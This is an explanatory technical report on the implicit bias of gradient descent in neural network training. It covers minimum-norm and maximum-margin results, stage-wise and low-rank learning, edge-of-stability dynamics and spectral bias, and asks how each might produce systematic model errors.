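# Implicit bias in gradient descent and the systematic errors of trained models

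## What implicit bias and average error mean

In machine learning, implicit bias, also called implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, when nobody has written that tendency into the procedure. It is unrelated to the unconscious prejudice that psychologists call implicit bias. This report is about the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is used to train almost all neural networks. The bias matters because two networks with identical scores on their training data can behave very differently on other data. Since it is present in every training run, it might also lead to the same mistakes in every run. Researchers disagree about how much it does so. Some attribute the shared mistakes of trained models to gradient descent, others to the design of the networks, and others to the data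 and the task.

### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and uses the weights to compute a prediction. Training is the search for weights that give good predictions, as measured by the loss, a number that grows as the predictions on the training examples move away from the right answers. With squared error, a common choice, the loss on one example is the square of the difference between the prediction and the right answer.

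The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope, computes the slopes again and repeats. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a short survey of the field, writes the step as

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η∇L(θ(t−1)),

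where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the slopes from one example or a small random batch instead of the whole training set, so each step is cheaper and somewhat noisy. SGD and its relatives, such as Adam, are optimisers: rules that turn gradients into weight changes.

A low loss on the training examples is only a means to generalisation, which is a model's success on inputs that were not in its training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, define the standard terms. The true risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same source as the training data. Its empirical error is the share of training examples it mislabels, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. Nobody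 can compute the true risk, so practitioners estimate it on a test set kept out of training.

The classical advice in statistics is to keep the gap small by keeping the model simple. Vardi illustrates this with points from a cubic curve plus a little noise. A polynomial of degree eight passes closer to those points than a cubic does, but predicts new ones worse. Contrary to the classical advice, many neural networks are overparameterised, which means that they have enough weights for many different settings to fit the training data exactly. All of these settings minimise the loss, so something other than the loss must determine which one training reaches.

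*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that large language models are often not overparameterised. Results about which exact fit gradient descent reaches therefore do not automatically apply to training on a large part of the internet. The same model may well become overparameterised when a developer fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples.

### An example with two weights

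Suppose a model with two weights predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, and its training set has one example, the input (1, 2) with the correct answer 5. The model fits this example exactly whenever w1 + 2·w2 = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3).

The squared error is (w1 + 2·w2 − 5)², and its gradient is 2(w1 + 2·w2 − 5) times (1, 2). Both weights start at zero, and the step size is 0.05. The first prediction is 0, which is 5 too low. The first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1), which raises the prediction to 2.5. The second step moves them to (0.75, 1.5), the third to (0.875, 1.75), and every further step halves the gap between the prediction and 5. Because each step is a multiple of (1, 2), the weights stay on the line that runs from zero in that direction. That line contains only one exact solution, (1, 2), so the weights converge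 to it.

This point is also the exact solution with the smallest norm, √(w1² + w2²). Its norm is about 2.24, against 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). The loss has no term that favours small weights. Adding a penalty λ(w1² + w2²) to the loss would change the solution to (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ), which approaches (1, 2) as λ shrinks towards zero. Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the same solution as an explicit penalty in the limit of zero strength, which is why the effect is called "implicit regularisation".

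The choice of weights affects predictions only on new inputs. For the input (2, −1), which is at right angles to the training example, the weights (1, 2) give 0, (3, 1) give 5 and (5, 0) give 10. The training data contain no evidence for any of these predictions. Gradient descent from zero predicts 0 every time the training is repeated, which is exactly right if the true answer is 0 and wrong by 10 if the true answer is 10.

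The solution also depends on the starting point. From (4, 0), the weights converge to (4.2, 0.4), the nearest exact solution. Vardi states this as the general rule for linear regression, and *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so neither gradient descent nor SGD can move the weights at right angles to all of them. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a combination of the training inputs, and a lemma in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) shows that the only exact solution of this form is the one with the smallest norm. A theorem in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also requires the step size to be small enough; in the example, steps above 0.2 make the error grow.

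The minimum-norm rule carries over only in part to real networks, which are not linear. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied a network with one layer of ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and replace negative ones with zero. Earlier work on these networks had shown that the rule holds exactly when the training inputs are all at right angles to one another, but that in the worst case no rule of this kind exists. Lai and colleagues proved that for random inputs with very many dimensions, training ends close to the minimum-norm solution with high probability.

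### The random-label experiment

Interest in implicit bias grew sharply after Zhang, Bengio and colleagues published *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with random ones. A cat might now be labelled a truck, so there was no pattern linking images to labels for a network to learn. They then trained standard image networks on these images with the same settings they had used for the true labels.

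Trained without any explicit regulariser, a small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes gives. Trained the same way on the true labels, it reached 100% in training and 85.75% on the test images. Fitting the random labels took only modestly longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, even though Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the purpose.

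The result ruled out the usual explanation of why networks generalise. As Sterkenburg and colleagues reconstruct it, classical theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the class of models that a procedure can return is simple, in the sense that it cannot fit arbitrary data. Even the subset of a network's possible models that SGD can reach is not simple in this sense, because the same training procedure returned models that fitted pure noise. Explicit regularisers did not explain the generalisation either. Adding two standard ones, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. This gain is useful but small compared with how far the network already was above the 10% expected from guessing.

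The remaining question was which of the many exact fits training reaches. Zhang and colleagues proved the minimum-norm result for linear models trained by SGD and suggested it as a direction for further work, but called the idea "only a very small piece of the generalization story". On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step halved the test error of their linear method while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, so the solution with the smaller norm made worse predictions.

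Later critics have questioned this inference. Wilson reproduced the central behaviour, fitting structured data well and noise perfectly, with a Gaussian process (a classical statistical model) and with a degree-150 polynomial whose higher-power terms are penalised more heavily. Both favour simple functions without SGD. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual model, as opposed to a whole class of models, to good generalisation, so gradient descent's preference for simple solutions does not yet explain why those solutions are right. Both objections are fair. The experiment establishes that something selects among exact fits, but not that the optimiser does.

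### Average error and variance

Whether a selection of this kind produces systematic mistakes is a question about errors over many runs, and statisticians have a standard way to divide those. Suppose four training runs estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and the estimates are 12, 13, 11 and 12. Their mean is 12, so the average error is 2. The estimates also scatter around their own mean, by 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the mean of the squares of these deviations, the variance, is 0.5. The mean squared error, taken directly from the four errors 2, 3, 1 and 2, is (4 + 9 + 1 + 4)/4 = 4.5. The parts add up:

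mean squared error = (average error)² + variance, or 4.5 = 4 + 0.5.

Averaging the four predictions would remove the 0.5 and leave the 4. Statisticians call the average error "bias", a word that has several other meanings in this field. When the right answers are themselves noisy, the error includes a third term for the noise, which no model could predict.

The division between bias and variance depends on what counts as a repetition. Suppose the four runs above shared one training set and differed only in their random starting weights, and four runs on a second training set of the same kind give 8, 9, 7 and 8. Over all eight runs, the mean is 10 and the average error is zero. The mean squared error is still 4.5, but all of it is now variance, with 0.5 from the starting weights and 4 from the training sets. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*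 (2020) treats the division as a choice that anyone measuring neural networks has to make, because the starting weights and random batches add sources of chance that the classical formula did not include.

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, measured the variance due to starting weights separately from the variance due to the training sample. For each network width, they trained 100 networks, using ten random seeds for each source of variance. They found that as overparameterised networks get wider, the variance due to starting weights shrinks, while the variance due to the training sample levels off. Two wide networks trained on the same data may therefore share a mistake that a fresh sample would have removed, so agreement between networks with different starting weights is weak evidence that gradient descent caused the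 mistake.

Studies of current language models often draw repeated answers from one trained model instead of repeating the training. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, drew at least 30 answers to each question from a fixed model, varying the random seed of the text generation and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Average error then appears as a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance as a tendency to pick different ones. This method is practical when a model costs too much to train twice, but it doesn't show whether a mistake would occur in every training run or is a quirk of the run that produced the model.

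All these averages are over repeated runs or samples for a fixed question. This is the main sense of "average error", but the phrase has two other uses that are easy to confuse with it.

One kind of average error is the mean signed error, which averages over inputs. A model that guesses 3 too high on half its inputs and 3 too low on the other half has a mean signed error of zero, even if every retrained copy makes the same mistakes. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) use this average for classifiers with labels 0 and 1. They subtract the true label from the predicted one and average over inputs. A positive result means the model predicts class 1 too often. If class 1 is already common, this is bias amplification. They call the bias systematic only if the result is still nonzero after also averaging over training sets.

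The other is an average over generations, where each model learns from the outputs of the one before, so the repetitions are not independent. If the first model's estimate is 1 too high by chance, the second model trains on that error, and an error that would cancel out across separate runs is passed on to every later model. Such chains can end in model collapse, a progressive loss of variety and accuracy.

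### Where systematic errors could come from

A gradient step does not use average error in the main sense. For a linear model, Zhang and colleagues write an SGD step as the step size times the error on the current example times that example's input. A run has no access to the errors of other runs or to its own errors on inputs outside the training set. The nearest exception is the mean signed error. If the model includes a constant offset, gradient descent on the full training set adjusts that offset until the signed errors on the training examples average to zero. Once an overparameterised network has zero error on every training example, the steps stop and its errors on other inputs remain. So gradient descent neither aims at systematic errors nor corrects them. It remains to explain whether and how training leaves such errors in the model.

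The three competing answers are hard to separate because a network's design, training dynamics and data act as one coupled system, as Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The first answer is that the optimiser is responsible, because its steps lead to one kind of solution, as they led to (1, 2) above, and a different rule would leave different errors.

The second view attributes implicit bias mainly to the architecture. Some functions correspond to far more settings of a network's weights than others, so almost any method of finding a good fit will tend to find the same kind of function. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they fit the data, and the resulting networks generalised competitively with ones trained by SGD.

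According to the third view, the errors come from the data and the objective, so a perfect optimiser would reproduce them. Leino and colleagues show that when the inputs carry little information and one class is more common, even the most accurate classifier possible predicts the common class too often. They also found that classifiers trained by gradient descent on too few examples overpredict the common class by more than this effect can explain, so one model's errors can have more than one of these causes.

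## How gradient descent chooses among solutions that fit the data

Theorems support the view that the optimiser causes systematic errors. For several kinds of model, mathematicians have proved which solution gradient descent reaches, or the order in which it learns the solution's parts. The simplest case is the minimum-norm result for the two-weight model above. That model used squared error, so training stopped once the prediction was right. Classifiers usually have a loss that never quite reaches zero, so their weights never stop changing.

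### The widest margin

Suppose a linear classifier has to separate two classes with labels +1 and −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. For each example, let u be this sum times the label, so u is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−u)), which is close to e^(−u) when u is large.

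The data are linearly separable if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every u and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise the loss, and the weights grow without limit during training. The predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, and usually many directions separate the classes. Since growth alone is enough to lower the loss, it isn't obvious why the direction would settle anywhere in particular.

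Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of a linear classifier's weights converges to the one with the largest margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, finds the same boundary by maximising the margin explicitly.

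When the loss on an example is close to e^(−u), where u is the example's distance from the boundary times the size of the weights, the example pushes the weights towards classifying it more firmly, with a strength of about e^(−u). Two examples with u = 1 and u = 2 push with strengths of about 0.37 and 0.14, so the closer one counts 2.7 times as much. Once the weights have grown tenfold in the same direction, the values of u are 10 and 20, and the closer example counts about 22,000 times as much. The examples nearest the boundary eventually supply almost the whole gradient, which turns the boundary away from them until no further turn would increase the smallest distance. The starting weights and the early steps stop mattering because they are small compared with everything added later.

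The same argument gives the speed. Let g be the value of u for the closest example. Each step adds an amount proportional to e^(−g) to g, so e^g grows by a roughly constant amount per step, and after t steps g is about log t. The loss, about e^(−g), falls like 1/t. The theorem is

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the smallest set of weights that gives every example u ≥ 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. Dividing by log t shows that the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, which is extremely slow. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 the loss falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the error in the direction only halves.

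The proof requires separable data, a loss with an exponential tail and a step size below a fixed limit, but it holds for any starting weights. With squared error the solution depended on the starting weights, whereas here every run on the same data approaches the same boundary and so makes the same mistakes on new inputs. When Soudry and colleagues trained the same linear model on the same data with Adam, it reached zero training error with a different boundary. This is good evidence that the optimiser determines which boundary training approaches, at least for linear models. The loss matters too. They cite a later proof that gradient descent does not approach the widest margin when the tail of the loss falls off only polynomially.

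Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network, a standard design for images, trained on CIFAR-10. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the norm of the weights roughly doubled and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, yet the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory predicts this combination, because as the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident about every image, and the loss rises on the ones it still gets wrong. The figures are weaker evidence that a widening margin reduces errors. By epoch 400 the network misclassified only 0.07% of its training images and 9.1% of the held-out ones, so the next 3,600 epochs lowered the held-out error by 0.2 percentage points.

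*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theorem to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks without constant offsets are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight. Because scaling the weights can raise the raw margin (here the smallest u on the training set), Lyu and Li divided it by the norm of the weights to the power L. They proved that once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. The difference between the smoothed and exact versions goes to zero as training continues.

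Lyu and Li's conclusion about the end point is weaker than the one for linear models. The direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for the largest margin. Only the largest-margin solution satisfies these conditions in a linear model, but other solutions can satisfy them in a deep network. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent ends with a margin smaller than the largest possible. For ReLU networks, their proof also replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, the path it follows in the limit of infinitely small steps.

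The effect also appears only after very long training. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant step size, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. A schedule that increased the step size as the loss fell raised the margin to about 0.0012 and drove the training loss below 10^(−800). Ordinary training stops long before the loss gets that low. Large language models, which are often not overparameterised, may never meet the theorem's conditions.

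More basically, the theorem concerns the size of the weights, but errors depend on the function the weights compute. Soudry and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to translate one into the other, except in special cases such as deep linear networks. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that the maximum-margin and minimum-norm results largely hold in restricted settings and do not extend directly to deep nonlinear models.

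### Learning in stages

The margin theorems describe the end of a very long training run. Training usually stops earlier, so the order in which networks learn things also affects their errors. The best-understood case is the deep linear network, a chain of layers with no nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, between them. Its weight matrices multiply into a single matrix, so depth changes how the network learns but doesn't let it compute anything more than one linear layer could.

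Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for this learning. They used the singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, with a strength s. In data about animals, a strong mode might link the features that distinguish birds from fish to whether an animal flies or swims, and a weak mode might separate canaries from robins.

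In a network with two layers of weights, one weight p can stand for the path from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer and another weight q for the path from there to its output pattern. The strength that the network has learned so far is a = pq, and the loss for this mode is ½(s − pq)². With very small steps, and with time in suitable units, gradient descent gives

dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq).

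If p and q start equal, they stay equal, and the learned strength follows da/dt = 2a(s − a). Because the rate of growth is proportional to a itself, a mode that starts near zero grows slowly at first, then quickly, and slows down again as it approaches s. From a starting value a0, the exact solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a0).

If two modes have strengths 4 and 1 and both start from a0 = 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its strength at about t = 1.04, when the weak one has reached less than 1% of its own. The weak mode does not reach half its strength until t = 3.45. If training stops at t = 2, the network has learned over 99.9% of the strong mode and about 5% of the weak one. A smaller starting value delays both modes but does not change their order. Every run that starts from a small value and stops at this point therefore makes much the same error, so averaging the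 runs would not remove it.

In a single layer, by contrast, each mode has only one weight, which follows da/dt = s − a. Starting near zero, every mode reaches half its strength at about t = 0.69, regardless of s. The staggered order comes from gradient descent acting on a product of weights. This result therefore supports attributing systematic errors to the optimiser and architecture together, rather than to the optimiser alone.

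The pauses between stages occur near saddle points, where every slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The first is at p = q = 0, where both slopes are zero because each weight's slope is multiplied by the other weight. Moving p and q in the same direction lowers the loss, and moving them in opposite directions raises it. In the example, the total loss starts at about 8.5 and drops to about 0.5 once the network has learned the strong mode. It stays near that level while the weights of the weak mode are still close to zero, then falls to zero. Saxe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that deep linear networks have no bad local minima, so training can slow down at a saddle but will eventually leave it. When the hidden layer has too few units to represent every mode, the network learns only the strongest ones.

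The exact solution assumes squared error, inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and small initial weights that give each mode its own separate path through the network. Simulations that started from small random weights stayed close to the formula. Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with tanh units on 32 items, each with 1,000 features, arranged in a tree of categories. It learned the modes along curves similar to the formula's, but they warn that the match probably depends on the problem.

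In such a category tree, stage-wise learning can produce semantic illusions, in which a learner attributes to an item a property that only related items have. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, lists these illusions among the features of child development that deep linear networks reproduce. They can occur because an early mode contains what a group has in common, and the network applies it to every member until it has learned the weaker mode that marks the exception. In this theory, the illusions disappear with enough training.

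In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extend the account to ReLU networks, convolutional networks and attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words. Simplicity bias here means that a network first learns functions it could compute with few units, which are hidden neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads, depending on the architecture. For example, a ReLU network first learns functions with few kinks.

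Two proven facts provide a route from a saddle with one effective unit to a saddle with two, and so on. First, a wide network contains the stationary points of every narrower network of the same design. In many architectures, adding a unit with zero weights at a stationary point changes neither the network's function nor its zero gradient. Second, two units with equal weights receive equal gradients and so stay equal, which keeps the network behaving as if it had one unit fewer.

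Whether training follows that route depends on how unequally the weights grow. In the linear case, suppose the starting weights have size ε and the two strongest modes have strengths s1 and s2. When the first mode reaches a size of about 1, the second is only about ε^(1 − s2/s1). With ε = 0.001 and strengths 4 and 1, this is about 0.006, and the stages are distinct. With strengths 4 and 3, it is about 0.18, and the stages begin to overlap. The data determine the order of the stages in the linear case, so it is the same in every run. For quadratic networks and a simplified form of attention, Zhang, Saxe and Latham attribute the stages to random differences between the units' starting weights, so the unit that moves first can change from run to run.

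The argument from these two facts to the actual path of training is partly heuristic and is worked out in detail only for two-layer linear and quadratic models. The same architectures can also learn smoothly, without plateaus, from different starting weights. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proves one nonlinear case. Under technical assumptions about how SGD runs, it shows that a two-layer network trained on a class of functions of Gaussian inputs learns the relevant inputs one after another, moving from saddle to saddle.

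### Low rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its modes with non-zero strength. A network that adds modes one at a time will stop at a low rank if a few modes are enough to fit its training data. The low rank can determine its predictions for cases where the data allow more than one answer.

Matrix completion is the usual test of which solution gradient descent chooses. Suppose a table has two rows and two columns. The first row is 1, 2 and the second is 2 followed by an unknown number. A model represents the table as the product of two smaller matrices, which makes it a two-layer linear network, and gradient descent fits the three known entries, which any number in the fourth cell allows it to do perfectly. The table with the smallest sum of squares has 0 in that cell, and the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the mode strengths, has 1. A rank-one table must have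 4 there, because its second row must be twice its first.

Gradient descent with a very small initialization fills in a number close to 4. It first grows a single mode, and because one mode can fit all the known entries, the loss reaches zero before a second has grown. This prediction is right if the rows really are proportional, but if the missing entry is actually 1, the model will be wrong by about 3 in every run with a small initialization.

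Before researchers had this stage-wise account, they looked for a norm that gradient descent minimises. According to Soudry and colleagues, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on the two factors finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm if the starting weights and steps are infinitesimally small. They supported the conjecture with theory and experiments but could not characterise the solution for ordinary starting weights or step sizes. The nuclear norm gives the wrong prediction for the small table above. For the exponential loss, however, a follow-up by the same group linked the outcome to a maximum margin measured by the nuclear norm. That result holds for any starting weights but needs extra assumptions about how the updates converge.

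Arora and colleagues argued instead for studying the growth of the modes directly, and for factorisations with more than two layers. If N equal weights in a chain carry a mode, its learned strength follows

da/dt = N·a^(2 − 2/N)·(s − a).

With N = 2, this is the earlier equation. At a = 0.001, the factor multiplying (s − a) is 0.002 for two layers and 0.0003 for three, so weak modes stay near zero for longer while strong ones grow. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) accordingly attributes a low-rank bias to depth, citing earlier work.

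Razin and Cohen then gave an example in which gradient descent makes every norm grow without limit. The table is again two-by-two. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right entry is 0, and the top left entry, x, is unknown. The determinant is the product of the top left and bottom right entries minus the product of the other two. Under a standard assumption about the starting weights, gradient flow on the factors cannot change the determinant's sign. If the determinant starts out positive, then as training brings the top right and bottom left entries close to 1, x times the bottom right entry must stay above about 1. Training also shrinks the bottom right entry towards 0, so x has to grow, and it is at least about 100 by the time that entry is 0.01.

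A small norm would require a small x, so no norm can explain this outcome. Rank explains it better, because the fitted table approaches rank one as x grows. Its two mode strengths always multiply to 1 and approach x and 1/x, so one mode increasingly dominates. The argument does not apply when the determinant starts out negative. Whether the prediction keeps growing can therefore depend on the random initialization, in which case it contributes to the variance as well as to the average error.

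The evidence for nonlinear networks is more limited. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep ReLU networks with small starting weights leave the saddle point where all weights are zero. Along the fastest escape direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. The guaranteed factor is only 2 at the sixteenth layer, and the result covers only the first stage of training.

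### The effect of the step size

Many of these results treat gradient descent as a smooth flow. Actual training takes steps of finite size, and the step size affects which solution the weights reach.

On the loss L = ½Sx², which has constant curvature S, one gradient descent step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS, whereas following the smooth gradient flow for time η multiplies it by e^(−ηS). With S = 1 and η = 0.1, the factors are 0.9 and 0.9048. Adding a small penalty on the squared gradient, (η/4)(Sx)², to the loss changes the flow's factor to 0.9003, much closer to that of the step. Barrett and Dherin argued in 2021 that this correction applies to gradient descent in general, so training behaves as if the loss contained a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every exact fit remains a possible end point, but the penalty can change which one training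 reaches.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) tested this correction on neural networks. It improved the match with gradient descent only slightly while training was stable, and it failed in a later phase they call the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and the smooth flow arises.

The edge is again easiest to see on the curve ½Sx². If S is greater than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and moves further from the minimum. This is why step sizes above 0.2 failed in the two-weight example. A network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, and the largest, called the sharpness, corresponds to S. Classical theory assumes that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training.

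In practice, the sharpness often reaches the threshold without training diverging. Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image network built on attention, on part of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness rose steadily and reached 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the direction of sharpest curvature, and the loss went up. But then the sharpness fell below 200, the swings died down, and the cycle began again. From then on, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fluctuated but fell over the long run.

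The swings reduce the sharpness. For example, the loss ½yx² has curvature y in the x direction. Its slope with respect to y is ½x², which is positive whether x is positive or negative. If x alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, its movements cancel out, but every step lowers y a little. Larger swings lower the curvature faster, and once the curvature is low enough, the swings shrink.

Cohen and colleagues turned this mechanism into an equation for the average path, the central flow. When only one direction is unstable, it is

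dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²(t)∇S],

where S is now the network's sharpness and σ²(t) is the average squared size of the swings. The second term is an implicit penalty on sharpness. They work out its strength by requiring it to cancel exactly the tendency of ordinary training to increase the sharpness, so that the sharpness stays at 2/η. The penalty disappears when no direction is unstable.

The derivation is informal, and the support for it is experimental. In the vision transformer run, the central flow stayed close to the weights that gradient descent reached, while the smooth flow without the penalty drifted away. This theory comes closer to describing ordinary networks than the others in this section, because it needs neither linear layers nor tiny starting weights. It assumes that every step uses the whole training set, and extending it to SGD remains an open problem, although other researchers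 have observed similar behaviour with small batches. It also doesn't explain why sharpness tends to rise during training.

Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum sharper than 2/η. At a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200, so the weights would swing away from a solution with sharpness 300 even if it fit the training data perfectly. How much this affects the model's errors depends on how the predictions of sharp and flat solutions differ.

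In *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, Chang and Khanna (2025) measure how far the training examples share the directions in which the loss curves. In a two-layer ReLU network, the examples share none of these directions if the network memorises each one with its own neuron, and most of them if it uses a few features for many examples. Chang and Khanna prove that solutions with more sharing can remain stable under SGD at larger step sizes, which would make SGD less likely to settle on memorisation when a solution with shared features exists. Their proofs approximate the loss by a quadratic around each minimum, and the network example uses synthetic data in which the label is the product of two input values. Even if the result carries over to real data, a shared feature may not be the right one, so this bias could remove some errors and make others more consistent.

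Measurements on larger networks do not support a general rule that flatter solutions make fewer mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, after fine-tuning on ImageNet with different settings. Among those trained on blended pairs of images, the sharper models had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. In a separate comparison of image networks on CIFAR-10, those with larger weight norms tended to have a smaller gap. These are correlations across training settings, which may have affected the gap in other ways. Still, they make it hard to predict a trained network's errors just from knowing that training favors flat or small-norm solutions.

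## How learning the easiest feature first causes errors

A network's errors are easier to trace from the order in which it learns functions than from the margin and flatness results, which describe its weights. Networks usually learn simple patterns before complicated ones. This tends to help, because the patterns that carry over to new data are often simple, while the noise in a training set is not. But learning simple patterns first causes errors when the right answer depends on something complicated, or when a simple pattern holds in the training data but not elsewhere.

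### Errors that disappear with training

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyzes one of the semantic illusions described above using four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A deep linear network first learns what all four have in common, then what distinguishes animals from plants, and only later what distinguishes the canary from the salmon.

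Only the canary can fly, so the correct value for "a salmon can fly" is 0. The network's prediction is the sum of contributions from each mode it has learned. The mode common to all items contributes ¼, the animal–plant mode another ¼, and the bird–fish mode −½. The network learns the modes in that order, so its prediction rises from 0 to ¼ and then to ½, and returns to 0 only when it learns to tell birds from fish.

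At the halfway stage the network also predicts ½ for the canary, whose correct value is 1. This is the best it can do while it treats the two animals alike. The squared errors add up to ½, whereas predicting 0 for both would give 1. Gradient descent reduces the total error over all items and properties, and here it does so by increasing the error on the salmon.

Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children's belief that worms have bones, which they cannot have learned from experience. They also proved that a single-layer network never makes such errors, because each prediction moves steadily towards the right value. Nonlinear networks can make longer-lasting errors.

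### Ways to measure simplicity

In the linear theory, the network learns the strongest associations in the data first. For nonlinear networks, researchers have had to propose other definitions of a simple function.

One measure of how easy a function is to learn is its frequency, which is low if the output changes slowly as the input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles over the interval and the fastest 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest and so contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error. Researchers call this preference for low frequencies spectral bias.

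Spectral bias can protect a network from noise. Rahaman and colleagues added wave-shaped noise to the labels of handwritten digits. High-frequency noise had little effect on the network's best result on held-out images, because the network learned the digits before it began to fit the noise. In one test, it matched the true labels after about 200 steps, and its error on them then rose as it fit the noise. Low-frequency noise did more damage because the network learned it early. But if training stops early, the network will also miss high-frequency variation in the true function.

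The effect extends beyond sine waves. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) describes 100 copies of an image network trained on an artificial classification task. The boundary they learned between the classes followed slow variations at first and fast ones only later. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers too. However, the changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower ones near the examples of each class. A function with lower frequencies everywhere would therefore not necessarily make fewer errors.

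Gradient descent may not be the only cause of these errors. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) treats spectral bias as a continuing obstacle for networks that solve differential equations, and notes that it also appears with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar error to how a model reads its input. The model studied, Chronos-Bolt, is a transformer pretrained to forecast many kinds of time series, and it groups successive readings into patches. On a signal combining a slow wave and a fast one, a version with 16 readings per patch largely failed to forecast the fast wave, while a version with one reading per patch did much better. With large patches, the model's attention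 went mostly to the slow components.

Another measure counts how many parts of the input a pattern involves. Low-order statistics are the frequencies of single values, pairs and other small groups. Suppose a data set consists of the strings 000, 011, 101 and 110, which all contain an even number of ones. Each digit is 1 half the time, and every pair of digits takes its four possible values equally often, so these frequencies don't reveal the rule. A model that learned only these frequencies would produce all eight three-digit strings equally often and break the rule half the time.

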